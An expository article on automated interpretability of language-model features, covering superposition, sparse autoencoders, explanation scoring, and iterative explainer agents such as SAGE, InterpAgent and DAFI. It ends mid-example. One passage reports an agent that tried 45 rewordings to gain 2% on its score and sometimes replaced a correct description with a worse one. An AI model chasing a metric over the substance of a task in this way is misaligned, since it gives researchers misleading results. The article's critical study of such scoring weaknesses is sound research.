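# What an automated explainer's search path reveals about feature structure

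## Features, automated explainers and search paths

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe, in ordinary words, what the internal parts of a neural network respond to. The network under study is called the target model, and each part to be described is called a unit, which is either a single neuron or a learned substitute for one. A second language model, the explainer, reads texts on which the unit is active and writes a description such as "names of European rivers". The first explainers stopped after writing one description. Newer ones test a proposed description by writing new texts and measuring the unit's response, then keep, revise or drop the description. Some researchers now draw conclusions about the unit from the record of this search as well as from the final description.

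### Activations, neurons and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each layer, represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. A list of $d$ numbers is also a point in a $d$-dimensional space, so researchers describe activations in terms of directions and angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word "neuron" for a coordinate that the architecture singles out. Typically, the architecture does this by applying a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, such as the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The architecture does not single out the coordinates of the residual stream, the running sum that a transformer passes from layer to layer, because one could rotate that whole space and undo the rotation in the weights that follow without changing what the model computes.

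A feature is a property of the input that the target model represents internally, such as "this text is in French". A sharper definition is hard to come by. Elhage and colleagues consider three and work with the one on which a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, while granting that this is slightly circular. Much of the field adds the assumption that features are directions. If feature $i$ is present with strength $s_i$ and has direction $w_i$, the activation vector is approximately

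$$x \approx \sum_i s_i w_i .$$

### One unit with several meanings, one space with too many features

A unit is polysemantic if it responds to two or more unrelated concepts, and monosemantic if it responds to one. Which label applies can depend on how the reader groups concepts. A neuron that fires on poodles and terriers has one meaning for a reader who groups both as dogs, but two for a reader who distinguishes breeds. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that evidence for monosemanticity depends on how finely one divides concepts, on the texts used for testing, and on the models that write and judge the description.

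Superposition is a property of the whole representation, and it occurs when a model represents more features than it has dimensions, which forces some of the feature directions to overlap. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it by training small networks to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and discarded the other three. When the features were absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, which means that reading off one feature also picks up a little of its neighbours.

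An even smaller case shows why the trade pays. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, store two features in a single number, $h = s_1 - s_2$, where each feature is independently 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. A positive $h$ means that the first feature is present, a negative $h$ the second. The reading fails only if both are present at once and cancel, which happens with probability $p^2$. The share of each feature's variance that this nonlinear reading recovers is

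$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p},$$

or about 95% when $p$ is 0.05. No linear reading of $h$ gets beyond one half, however rare the features.

Polysemanticity and superposition often occur together, but neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues give an example in which two features occupy two neurons, one each, and the space is then rotated by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, so both are polysemantic if the features are unrelated. The features are still not in superposition, because there are only two of them in two dimensions, at right angles, and rotating back recovers the original arrangement. The rotation changed how the features line up with the neurons but not the angle between the features.

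The link from superposition to polysemantic neurons is firmer, because a layer with more features than neurons cannot give every feature its own neuron. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats superposition as a possible cause of some polysemantic neurons. An explainer that studies one unit receives one number per token, which may be enough to find two meanings, but establishing superposition requires the directions of many features, the overlaps between them, and a way to recover the features.

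### Sparse autoencoders and their latents

If neurons mix features, a natural response is to look for better units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network, trained to rewrite the target model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the form that Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, use, with the symbols slightly changed, the encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer vector $z$:

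$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_e\big).$$

The decoder rebuilds the original from it:

$$\hat{x} = W_d z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

Training adjusts the weight matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the offsets $b$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the entries of $z$, so that most are zero on any given token, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, with its own activation on every token and its own direction, a column of $W_d$. Many papers call latents "features", which blurs the difference between what the SAE has learned and what the target model represents. The loss rewards reconstruction and sparsity. Whether the latents also match the model's features is a separate and disputed question, according to *Sparse Autoencoders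 for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies.

The match can be imperfect in two well-known ways, and *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) documents both in SAEs for Google's Gemma-2-2B. In feature splitting, several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent in a small dictionary. For example, a small dictionary might have a single latent for tokens that start with the letter L, but Chanin and colleagues found one for lowercase "l" and another for uppercase "L". Both are intelligible but narrower than one might have expected.

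Absorption is harder to spot. One latent in their study seemed to stand for "starts with S" and fired on most such tokens, but it did not fire on "short". A different latent, specific to the word "short", fired instead and supplied the "starts with S" direction along with its own. Training arrives at this arrangement because of the sparsity penalty. Suppose the two directions are at right angles, each is present with strength 1, and the columns of $W_d$ have length 1. Firing two latents then adds a penalty of $2\lambda$, while firing one latent that points along the sum adds only $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda$, with equally good reconstruction. As a result, the general latent fails to fire on some tokens that fit its description, and nobody would guess which ones from the description.

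### Descriptions and their scores

*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), introduced the one-shot explanation, which is written once from example texts with no further testing. The researchers showed GPT-4 passages on which a neuron of the older model GPT-2 was active and asked for a short explanation. They then had GPT-4 use only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token, and scored the explanation by comparing the predictions with the real values. OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons. The vast majority scored poorly, and only a little over 1,000 reached 0.8. OpenAI listed polysemanticity as one possible reason, since a neuron that stands for many distinct concepts may have no short description.

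Simulation, as this way of scoring came to be known, is still in use. The score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations $a_i$ and the predicted ones $\hat{a}_i$ over all tokens $i$ in the test passages:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_i - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{a}_i - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}} .$$

Simulation takes a lot of compute, so Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, proposed less demanding tests that treat the description as a classifier. In detection, a scoring model receives whole passages and predicts which of them activate the unit. In fuzzing, it receives passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether the right tokens are marked. Results from either test are often summarized as balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates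 on positive and negative items, which is 0.5 for guessing. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, use a fourth score, purity, which measures whether the unit's high activations occur only for the concept described.

Simulation and detection scores catch different mistakes. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. The broad description can still score well in simulation, because a simulator that marks every "stop" correlates well with the latent's actual activations. Detection can expose the error if the negative passages contain other uses of "stop", but randomly drawn passages seldom do. Paulo and colleagues found that the choice of examples also affects the description. An explainer shown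 only the strongest activations tends to write a specific description that misses the rest of the unit's behaviour, while examples from the whole range of activation can lead to a description that is too vague.

Even a high fuzzing score may depend little on the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE latents and their descriptions. The code behind these runs marked only the strongly active tokens in positive items, but set the number of marks in negative items by counting all active tokens, so negatives carried 3.6 marks on average and positives 1.9. A rule that was given the negatives' mark count and only counted marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions. Chen did not find that published rankings of latents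 are wrong, but the absolute level of a fuzzing score is weak evidence that a description is right.

### From labelling to experiment

Researchers were dissatisfied with one-shot labels early on. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), tested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 neurons and found high error rates even among the most confident explanations. OpenAI had already raised scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, measuring their activations and revising the explanation. In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) let a language model choose its own inputs, observe the outputs and update its hypotheses. On their benchmark of more than 2,000 functions with known answers, this agent beat methods that only read examples, but the best version still failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. In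 *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) introduced MAIA, an agent that they applied to neurons in vision models. MAIA generates and edits images to test its guesses. For example, it might replace a bow tie with a plain shirt and measure the neuron's activation again. Rott Shaham and colleagues warned that MAIA still needed human steering to avoid confirmation bias and conclusions from small samples. As a partial remedy, they let it pass images to a fresh copy of the underlying model that had no record of the earlier experiments. Three later systems apply the approach to SAE latents in language models: Han and colleagues' SAGE, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), and the agent in *From Input to Output* (2026).

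### The search path

A search path is the ordered record of such an investigation. In notation adapted from Han and colleagues, a search of $n$ steps on a unit $u$ has the path

$$P = \big((H_1, T_1, a_1, v_1), \ldots, (H_n, T_n, a_n, v_n)\big), \qquad a_t = u(T_t).$$

Here $H_t$ is the hypothesis under test at step $t$, $T_t$ is the test text, $a_t$ is the unit's activation on that text, and $v_t$ is the verdict, such as accept, refine or reject. If the hypothesis is right, a positive test should activate the unit and a negative test should leave it inactive. An invented path for the "stop" latent might run as follows.

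| $t$ | Hypothesis $H_t$ | Test text $T_t$ | Activation $a_t$ | Verdict $v_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the word "stop" | "The bus will stop here." (positive) | none | refine |
| 2 | "stop" after "don't" | "Don't stop now." (positive) | high | keep testing |
| 3 | "stop" after "don't" | "She won't stop singing." (negative) | high | refine |
| 4 | "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | "I can't stop laughing." (negative) | none | accept |

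The final description is the hypothesis in the last row. The path also contains two failed hypotheses, one too broad and one too narrow. Another explainer could have begun with the last hypothesis and accepted it after one test, and the latent would have been the same. A reader could therefore mistakenly infer from the failures that the latent has two triggers, or that it is a fragment of a wider feature for negated commands. Only the activation column comes from the target model and its SAE. The explainer wrote everything else and chose which texts to measure activations on.

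The question is whether the path $P$ provides evidence about the unit beyond the final description $D$. For a structural property $S$, such as being polysemantic, this means asking whether $\Pr(S \mid P, D)$ differs from $\Pr(S \mid D)$. In one sense it trivially does, because the path contains measurements, and any list of texts and activations is data about the unit. A harder question is whether the course of the search is also evidence, including how many hypotheses failed, in what order, and which rivals remained at the end. Some systems already rely on it. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system flags a unit as polysemantic when semantically distinct hypotheses finish with comparable support.

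A minimum requirement is that the course of the search should depend more on the unit than on the luck of the run. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in a measurement that comes from stable differences between the things measured:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}} .$$

For the number of rejected hypotheses, for example, $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between units and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance between repeated searches on the same unit. If the between-unit share of the total variance were near zero, that would mean the count reflects chance. A share near one would rule out chance, but the count could still reflect a bias in the explainer, such as consistently performing poorly on units that respond to computer code.

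## How an iterative explainer proposes, tests and drops hypotheses

Counting rejected hypotheses only works for explainers that reject them, and not all do. SAGE gives each hypothesis a verdict. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's InterpAgent ranks hypotheses against one another. DAFI, the agent in *From Input to Output*, revises whichever part of its description scores badly. The same latent would leave a different kind of record in each system, so using a search path as evidence requires knowing which procedure produced it.

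### SAGE: four hypotheses and four verdicts

SAGE, which Han and colleagues released in November 2025, divides the explainer's work among four roles. An Explainer forms hypotheses, a Designer writes test texts, an Analyzer interprets the activations, and a Reviewer checks all of this work. GPT-5 fills all four roles, with different instructions for each.

A search begins with the ten texts in Neuronpedia's sample on which the latent is most active. In the main experiments, GPT-5 always wrote four hypotheses from these texts, whether the latent had one obvious trigger or several. The prompt required each hypothesis to be specific and testable ("English -tion suffixes", not "English words"), and at least one to be a negative control, a claim about what will leave the latent inactive. Han and colleagues also tried starting with 5, 10 and 15 hypotheses. The predictive score, explained below,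 rose from 0.648 to 0.664 and then to 0.667, but the additional hypotheses were often redundant.

Each hypothesis then goes through its own cycle of tests. GPT-5 writes a short text that should activate the latent if the hypothesis is right, the target model processes the text, and the SAE returns the latent's activation. GPT-5 compares this with the prediction and chooses one of four verdicts:

- **Accept:** the text activates the latent strongly, as predicted, and the hypothesis stands.
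- **Reject:** repeated tests produce no meaningful activation or keep contradicting the hypothesis, and SAGE drops it.
- **Refine:** the result matches in part, so GPT-5 rewrites the hypothesis and prepares a new test.
- **Refute:** the result contradicts the prediction, but the hypothesis stays as it is while GPT-5 writes a different test to find out why.

The last name is misleading, since a "refuted" hypothesis survives for another round. Anyone who counts failures in a SAGE log has to decide whether to include these. In symbols, with $i$ for the hypothesis and $t$ for the turn, the step is

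$$\big(H_i^{(t+1)},\, T_i^{(t+1)},\, v_i^{(t)}\big) = \mathrm{Transition}\big(H_i^{(t)},\, T_i^{(t)},\, a_i^{(t)}\big),$$

which looks like a fixed rule. In practice the transition function is a prompt. If a latent reaches 20 on its strongest texts and 6 on a test text, GPT-5 decides whether that is a partial match or a failure.

Testing ends when every hypothesis has been accepted or rejected, or when the search reaches its turn limit. The Reviewer then checks whether each hypothesis has had at least two or three tests and can trigger a few more. After at most three reviews, GPT-5 writes the final description from the accepted hypotheses. If several accepted hypotheses do not overlap, SAGE treats the latent as polysemantic.

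Latent 5125 in layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B is one of the published examples. Neuronpedia's one-shot description was that it responds to multithreading synchronization and thread safety, especially locks, which stop two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. That description leaves it unclear whether the latent also responds to the word "lock" outside programming, so SAGE tested it on both code and everyday text. The latent fired on locking code in several programming languages, including Python's `RLock`, C++'s `mutex` and Java's `synchronized`. It did not fire on "He turned the lock on the door", and it stayed at baseline on ordinary prose containing "unlock" or "Sherlock". The final description lists the code constructs and explicitly excludes the everyday uses.

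The sentence about the door settled the question, which rereading the ten starting texts could not have done if they were all code. We don't know how directly SAGE reached its final description, because Han and colleagues print that description and some of the tests, but not the four starting hypotheses or the sequence of verdicts.

Descriptions also became narrower in other examples. Neuronpedia described a latent in GPT-OSS-20B as responding to land-based contexts such as habitats, ecosystems and animals. SAGE found that it responds to the word "terrestrial" itself and to fragments of it, and weakly to "aquatic" when the two words appear in the same list.

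### How much SAGE gains over a one-shot description

In the main experiment, Han and colleagues studied three target models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Google's Gemma-2-2B. In each, they sampled ten latents at random from each of layers 3, 7, 11 and 23, for a total of 120. The Qwen3-4B latents came from a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to predict a component's output from its input. The baseline, Neuronpedia's one-shot procedure, also used GPT-5 as the explainer and started from the same texts, so a better language model cannot account for the difference.

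The table below reports two scores, generative accuracy and predictive accuracy. To measure generative accuracy, a language model writes new sentences from the description alone. The score is the share of those sentences that push the latent above half of its highest activation in the ten starting texts. Predictive accuracy is the simulation score from the previous section, computed on texts that the explainer had not seen. Each cell gives the one-shot score followed by SAGE's.

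| Target model | Score | Layer 3 | Layer 7 | Layer 11 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | generative | 0.26 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.77 | 0.30 → 0.52 | 0.12 → 0.67 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | predictive | 0.62 → 0.80 | 0.60 → 0.71 | 0.67 → 0.71 | 0.52 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4B | generative | 0.22 → 0.54 | 0.25 → 0.54 | 0.12 → 0.23 | 0.09 → 0.28 |
| Qwen3-4B | predictive | 0.68 → 0.72 | 0.64 → 0.66 | 0.65 → 0.65 | 0.65 → 0.67 |
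| Gemma-2-2B | generative | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.30 → 0.80 | 0.36 → 0.56 | 0.28 → 0.56 |
| Gemma-2-2B | predictive | 0.68 → 0.83 | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.70 → 0.74 | 0.64 → 0.67 |

Averaged over the twelve settings, generative accuracy rises from 0.30 to 0.59 and predictive accuracy from 0.64 to 0.71. The larger gain is on the task SAGE already performs during its search, writing a text and checking whether the latent fires. The gain is still meaningful, because a description that lets someone produce activating text has captured something about the latent. But with ten latents per setting, the smaller predictive differences could easily be noise.

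In layer 11 of Qwen3-4B, only 23% of the sentences written from SAGE's descriptions strongly activated the latent. A search can therefore end with accepted hypotheses and still produce a description that mostly fails on new text.

### InterpAgent: rivals ranked on seven metrics

InterpAgent, which Marin-Llobet and Ferrando published in May 2026, has two parts. FeatureFinder looks for latents that respond more to one group of prompts than to others, such as Spanish prompts in a set covering several languages. FeatureExplainer takes one latent from FeatureFinder or the user and searches for a description of it.

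The search starts from one or more seed hypotheses, which can come from the user, an existing label or the latent's top-activating texts. For each hypothesis, the explainer writes 12 texts that should activate the latent and 12 closely matched ones that should not, and measures the activations. It then scores the hypothesis on seven metrics.

| Metric | What it measures | Source of the judgement |
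|---|---|---|
| Detection F1 | how well the hypothesis helps to sort activating from non-activating texts | language model |
| Fuzzing F1 | how often highlighted tokens seem responsible for the activation, given the hypothesis | language model |
| Surprisal AUROC | how much better activating texts fit the hypothesis than controls do | language model |
| Judge coherence | how well the hypothesis fits the top-activating texts, from 0 to 10 | language model |
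| Embedding similarity | whether the hypothesis is closer in meaning to activating texts than to controls | sentence-embedding model |
| p-value | how unlikely the difference in activation between the two sets of texts would be by chance | measured activations |
| Cohen's $d$ | the size of that difference, in standard deviations | measured activations |

Some of the metrics' names overstate what they measure. "Fuzzing F1", for example, is the share of "yes" answers when the explainer highlights one or two random tokens in an activating text, which is not an F1 score.

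The seven metrics have different scales, so InterpAgent converts each into a ranking of the hypotheses and averages the ranks. If $r_m(h)$ is the position of hypothesis $h$ on metric $m$, with 1 the best, then

$$\bar r(h) = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{m=1}^{7} r_m(h),$$

and the hypothesis with the lowest average leads. InterpAgent also filters out any hypothesis that another one matches or beats on every metric and strictly beats on at least one. This never changes the leader, because such a hypothesis already has a worse average rank.

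Four of the seven metrics in the average are language-model ratings. The p-value and Cohen's $d$ almost always rank the hypotheses in the same order because, with $n$ texts in each set, the test statistic behind the p-value is $t = d\sqrt{n/2}$.

After each ranking, the explainer uses the leader's weakest metrics to decide what to change. Poor detection suggests that the description is too broad, for instance, and poor fuzzing that it has latched onto an accidental cue. The revision must differ from earlier attempts in both meaning and structure. The search has converged when three conditions hold together:

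- the same hypothesis has stayed on top for consecutive iterations;
- its average rank has improved by less than 0.5;
- new negative tests have turned up no further counterexamples.

Otherwise the search runs until it reaches its revision limit, which was four in the main experiment. The system prompt that Marin-Llobet and Ferrando publish instead ends the search after three iterations by default, or earlier if test accuracy reaches 80% and the explainer's confidence reaches 85%. Path length therefore depends on which rule was in force, so two InterpAgent logs are comparable only if their settings match.

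Latent 9004 in layer 0 shows that refinement can improve a description, and also how noisy the ranking is. The one-shot description, about expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting, missed that the latent responds to informal French. All four revisions mentioned French and ranked above the one-shot description. The second revision ranked best, with an average rank of 1.92, followed by the first (2.28), the fourth (3.21) and the third (3.50).

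The first and third revisions are nearly identical. One describes French colloquial expressions and syntax in informal discussions of technology and troubleshooting, and the other describes informal French syntax and colloquial phrases in discussions of the same topics. Yet Cohen's $d$ was 2.24 for the first and −0.72 for the third, so the third revision's supposed positives activated the latent less than the controls did. Because the hypotheses are so similar, this difference most likely comes from the test texts. The example also suggests that asking for diverse revisions does not always produce them.

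### Do InterpAgent's revisions beat chance?

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured how often a revision ranked above the same language model's one-shot description. A revision came first for 63.5% of latents with GPT-4o mini, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet. They conclude that refinement consistently beats the one-shot baseline and that stronger explainers gain more from it.

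The following comparison with chance is not theirs. A search with four revisions produces five descriptions, and the one-shot description is only one of them. If all five were interchangeable, each would come first a fifth of the time, so a revision would win in

$$1 - \frac{1}{5} = 80\%$$

of cases without any improvement at all. Against that figure, Gemini 2.5 Pro's revisions perform at chance level. Claude 4 Sonnet's are slightly above it, but on only 60 latents. The one-shot description won 10 times where chance predicts 12, and a result at least that low would occur about a third of the time by luck. GPT-4o mini's revisions fall well short. Its one-shot descriptions won almost twice as often as they would have if the revisions had been equally good.

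The breakdown by iteration, in percent of latents for which each description ranked first, points the same way.

| Explainer and layer | Latents | One-shot | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 | Revision 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, 17 | 60 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 17 | 200 | 20.5 | 24.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 13 | 100 | 21.0 | 27.0 | 18.0 | 21.0 | 13.0 |
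| GPT-4o mini, 17 | 100 | 34.0 | 6.0 | 18.0 | 19.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, 13 | 1,500 | 39.1 | 9.1 | 17.6 | 16.2 | 18.1 |
| Chance, if all five are interchangeable | | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The three rows for Claude and Gemini do not differ significantly from an even split (chi-squared test, smallest p-value 0.27). GPT-4o mini's first revision won only 6% to 9% of the time, so it usually made the description worse by InterpAgent's own ranking. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando write that the gains tend to appear within the first one or two iterations. That fits Gemini's rows best, but even there the pattern could be noise.

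The chance figure would be lower if some searches stopped early. For a search that stops after $k$ revisions, it is $k/(k+1)$, which is 50% for one revision and 67% for two. The published win rates do not include how many searches stopped early. Many must have run to the end, since the fourth revision won 13% to 23% of the time. But if half had stopped after two revisions, the overall chance figure would be about 73%, and Gemini and Claude would beat it.

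The 80% chance figure also assumes that the five descriptions differ from one another equally. If the four revisions paraphrase one idea, as they do for the French latent, the comparison is closer to one between two ideas, and the chance figure moves towards 50%. Comparing the one-shot description directly with the last revision would avoid both problems, because chance would then be 50% regardless of the search's length. The win rates do not establish that refinement improves the typical description, although it clearly did for the French latent.

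### An independent test with no gain

Other researchers have tried the same approach with mixed results. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* (Maher, Schrader and Ayonrinde, 2026) suggests that some features seem unexplainable only because earlier studies gave the explainer a single attempt. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent that could write positive and negative tests, amplify a latent during text generation and score its own descriptions. They compared it with Delphi, EleutherAI's tool for one-shot descriptions, on 27 latents of Gemma-2-2B. The agent averaged 81.6% on detection, fuzzing and an embedding-based score, compared with Delphi's 83.8%. Each produced the best description for 13 latents.

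The remaining win went to human experts, who averaged only 67.6%. Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that the scores penalise careful descriptions. For one latent, the experts' description covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date" and scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's shorter "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%. If they are right, the agent's failure to beat Delphi may be partly due to the scoring. That failure is also consistent with SAGE's results, because SAGE's large gains were in generative accuracy, which Parkhamchuk and Payne did not measure.

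Their account of the agent's behaviour is more directly relevant to search paths. On long runs, the agent lost track of early findings, and in several cases it reached a correct description midway and then replaced it with a worse one. On one latent, it hypothesised that the latent was polysemantic, tested four theories in five rounds, and then tried 45 rewordings in pursuit of a 2% higher score without investigating further. Counting the hypotheses in that log would give a large number, nearly all of it from the agent's attempts to raise its score.

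### DAFI: testing what a latent does to the output

SAGE and, by default, InterpAgent's ranking cover only which texts activate a latent. DAFI (September 2026) also covers what the latent does once it is active. *From Input to Output* gives the example of a latent that fires on "cat" and "kitten" and, when amplified, makes words such as "cute" and "lovely" more likely to come next. DAFI's description of a latent has three parts: an input hypothesis about the texts that activate it, an output hypothesis about the words it promotes, and a functional hypothesis about how the two are connected.

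For the input hypothesis, a language model writes texts that should activate the latent and boundary texts that are close in meaning but should not. Coverage is the share of the former that do activate it, and rejection is the share of the latter that do not. The input score combines them as a harmonic mean,

$$S_{\mathrm{in}} = \frac{2 \times \text{coverage} \times \text{rejection}}{\text{coverage} + \text{rejection}},$$

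which is low if either one is low. For the output hypothesis, DAFI amplifies the latent in texts where it is already active and records which next words become more or less likely. The output score rewards a hypothesis for covering promoted words and penalises it for covering suppressed ones. A language model rates the functional hypothesis from 1 to 5.

A description passes if coverage and rejection both reach 0.8, the output score reaches 0.5 and the functional rating is at least 4. If it misses any of these thresholds, the agent makes the smallest repair that the evidence supports and reruns only the steps that the repair affects. If rejection is low, for example, the agent adds explicit exclusions and harder boundary texts. The agent continues for up to ten rounds and returns the best-scoring version. The first description of one latent in layer 18 mixed "added" with words about supplements.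 After five rounds, the description covered words for adding in several languages, including "append" and "bolt on", and excluded "extra" and "supplementary".

The share of descriptions that passed every test rose from 8% to 80% on 250 latents of Gemma-2-2B. Some of this rise may come from selection, because DAFI chooses the best of several rounds using the same scores that the paper reports. This favours rounds whose test texts happened to produce high scores.

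The paper also compares DAFI with SAGE on 100 latents, where DAFI's input score was 91.4% and SAGE's was 78.3%. SAGE did worse on rejection, at 72.8%, meaning that more than a quarter of the boundary texts its description excluded still activated the latent. DAFI has an advantage here because it uses this measure to guide its repairs and SAGE does not. Even so, the result suggests that SAGE's negative tests often don't reach the latent's actual boundary.

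DAFI can also gather its own starting evidence by placing nearly every token in the model's vocabulary in a short template. For one layer-18 latent, none of the 255,994 tokens produced any activation on its own. When the agent put "Despite" in front of them, 39 did, including "soundness", "flawless" and "manageable". The first scan alone would have missed this latent's fairly clear trigger.

Output tests find things that input tests alone would miss. A language model, with author review, compared the input and output hypotheses for 215 latents where both had passed. The two hypotheses expressed the same concept in only 29.3% of cases. More often they differed but were intelligibly connected, as with a latent that responds to tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. In the remaining 7%, the evidence established no connection. One such latent responds to the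 word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst". An explainer that mixed input and output evidence could produce two unrelated descriptions of a latent that has only one kind of trigger.

DAFI's search length varies a good deal between latents. The average across 250 latents was 2.92 rounds; 145 needed no more than two, and eight reached the limit of ten. The length also depends on the agent's experience, so a long search doesn't necessarily mean that a latent is complicated. DAFI stores successful repairs as reusable lessons. After it had worked through 120 other latents, the average number of rounds on a fixed set of 50 fell from 4.00 to 2.42, and the share that passed rose from 58% to 92%.

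### What the systems record and discard

All three systems keep much of the search path while they work, but their final outputs include far less of it. Only SAGE gives verdicts that a reader could count as rejections.

| System | Judgement on a hypothesis | What the system records | What it discards or leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | accept, reject, refine or refute, as GPT-5 decides | every hypothesis with its test texts and activations | rejected hypotheses, when it writes the final description |
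| InterpAgent | average rank on seven metrics | the sequence of hypotheses, criticisms, test accuracy and rankings, in a file for each latent | all but the latent's identifier, description and confidence score, in the summary file; latents unrelated to the topics under study, if the user turns on deletion |
| DAFI | pass or fail on input, output and functional scores | the evidence and scores from each round, and successful repairs as lessons for later latents | all rounds but the best, in the interpretation it returns; failed repairs, when it stores lessons |

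## What the explainer contributes to its own search path

SAGE logs every hypothesis that GPT-5 rejects, but the number of rejections depends on GPT-5 as well as on the latent, because GPT-5 also proposes the hypotheses, writes the tests and decides what counts as a failure. A latent with five rejected hypotheses is therefore not necessarily more complicated than one with none. By basic probability, if the log is complete and GPT-5 knew nothing else about the latent, the texts and their activations contain all the log's evidence about the latent, and the number of rejections adds none.

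### What cancels when two claims are compared

Let $\theta$ be a claim about the unit, for example that it has two meanings. Let $E$ stand for the starting texts with their activations, and $R_{t-1}$ for everything on record before step $t$, including $E$. The probability of the whole record under $\theta$ is

$$\Pr(E, P \mid \theta) = \Pr(E \mid \theta)\prod_{t=1}^{n} \underbrace{\Pr(H_t, T_t \mid R_{t-1}, \theta)}_{\text{choices}}\; \underbrace{\Pr(a_t \mid T_t, R_{t-1}, \theta)}_{\text{activation}}\; \underbrace{\Pr(v_t \mid H_t, T_t, a_t, R_{t-1}, \theta)}_{\text{verdict}} .$$

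The activation factor leaves out the hypothesis $H_t$ because the target model processes only the text.

Now suppose that the explainer sees the unit only through the record. In SAGE, for instance, GPT-5 reads ten texts and then the results of its own tests. Given the same record, it is equally likely to propose a particular hypothesis whether the latent has one meaning or two, because it has no other way of telling. The choice factor then doesn't depend on $\theta$, and neither does the verdict factor. Anyone comparing two claims divides one probability by the other, and both factors cancel:

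$$\Lambda = \frac{\Pr(E \mid \theta_1)}{\Pr(E \mid \theta_2)} \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{\Pr(a_t \mid T_t, R_{t-1}, \theta_1)}{\Pr(a_t \mid T_t, R_{t-1}, \theta_2)} .$$

This is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the prior odds of $\theta_1$ against $\theta_2$ by $\Lambda$ gives the odds after the search.

The probabilities assigned to activations reflect uncertainty in the claim, since a fixed model normally gives the same activation each time it processes the same text. For example, "responds to Socrates" doesn't specify how strongly the unit responds or whether a passing mention is enough.

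Statisticians who design experiments one at a time use the same algebra. *Recursive Nested Filtering for Efficient Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design* (2024) splits each step into a term for the outcome and a term for the policy that picks the next experiment. Only the outcome term contains the unknown parameter. The likelihood in *Action-BED* (2026) also conditions each outcome on the earlier ones, as the formula above does. *Implicit Deep Adaptive Design* (2021) uses a simpler product without the history because it assumes that past outcomes don't matter once the parameter and the design are known. That assumption would suit a $\theta$ that fixed the unit's response to every possible text, but not a loose verbal claim, because a strong response to one Socrates text makes a strong response to the next more likely.

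The order of the tests does not affect the posterior either. The product of the activation factors is the joint probability of all the activations given all the texts, which is the same whichever text came first. A proof in *Deep Adaptive Design* (2021) relies on the posterior's invariance to order. Two explainers that ran the same tests in opposite orders have therefore gathered identical evidence about the unit, even if one rejected four hypotheses along the way and the other rejected none.

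### A unit that fires on Socrates and on Los Angeles

A hypothetical unit fires on texts about Socrates and texts about Los Angeles. Claim $\theta_1$ is that it responds to both topics, and $\theta_2$ is that it responds only to Socrates. An explainer begins with the hypothesis "Greek philosophers", drops it when a text about Plato leaves the unit inactive, and settles on "Socrates". It then runs six tests on texts about Socrates, and all six succeed. The probabilities below are invented.

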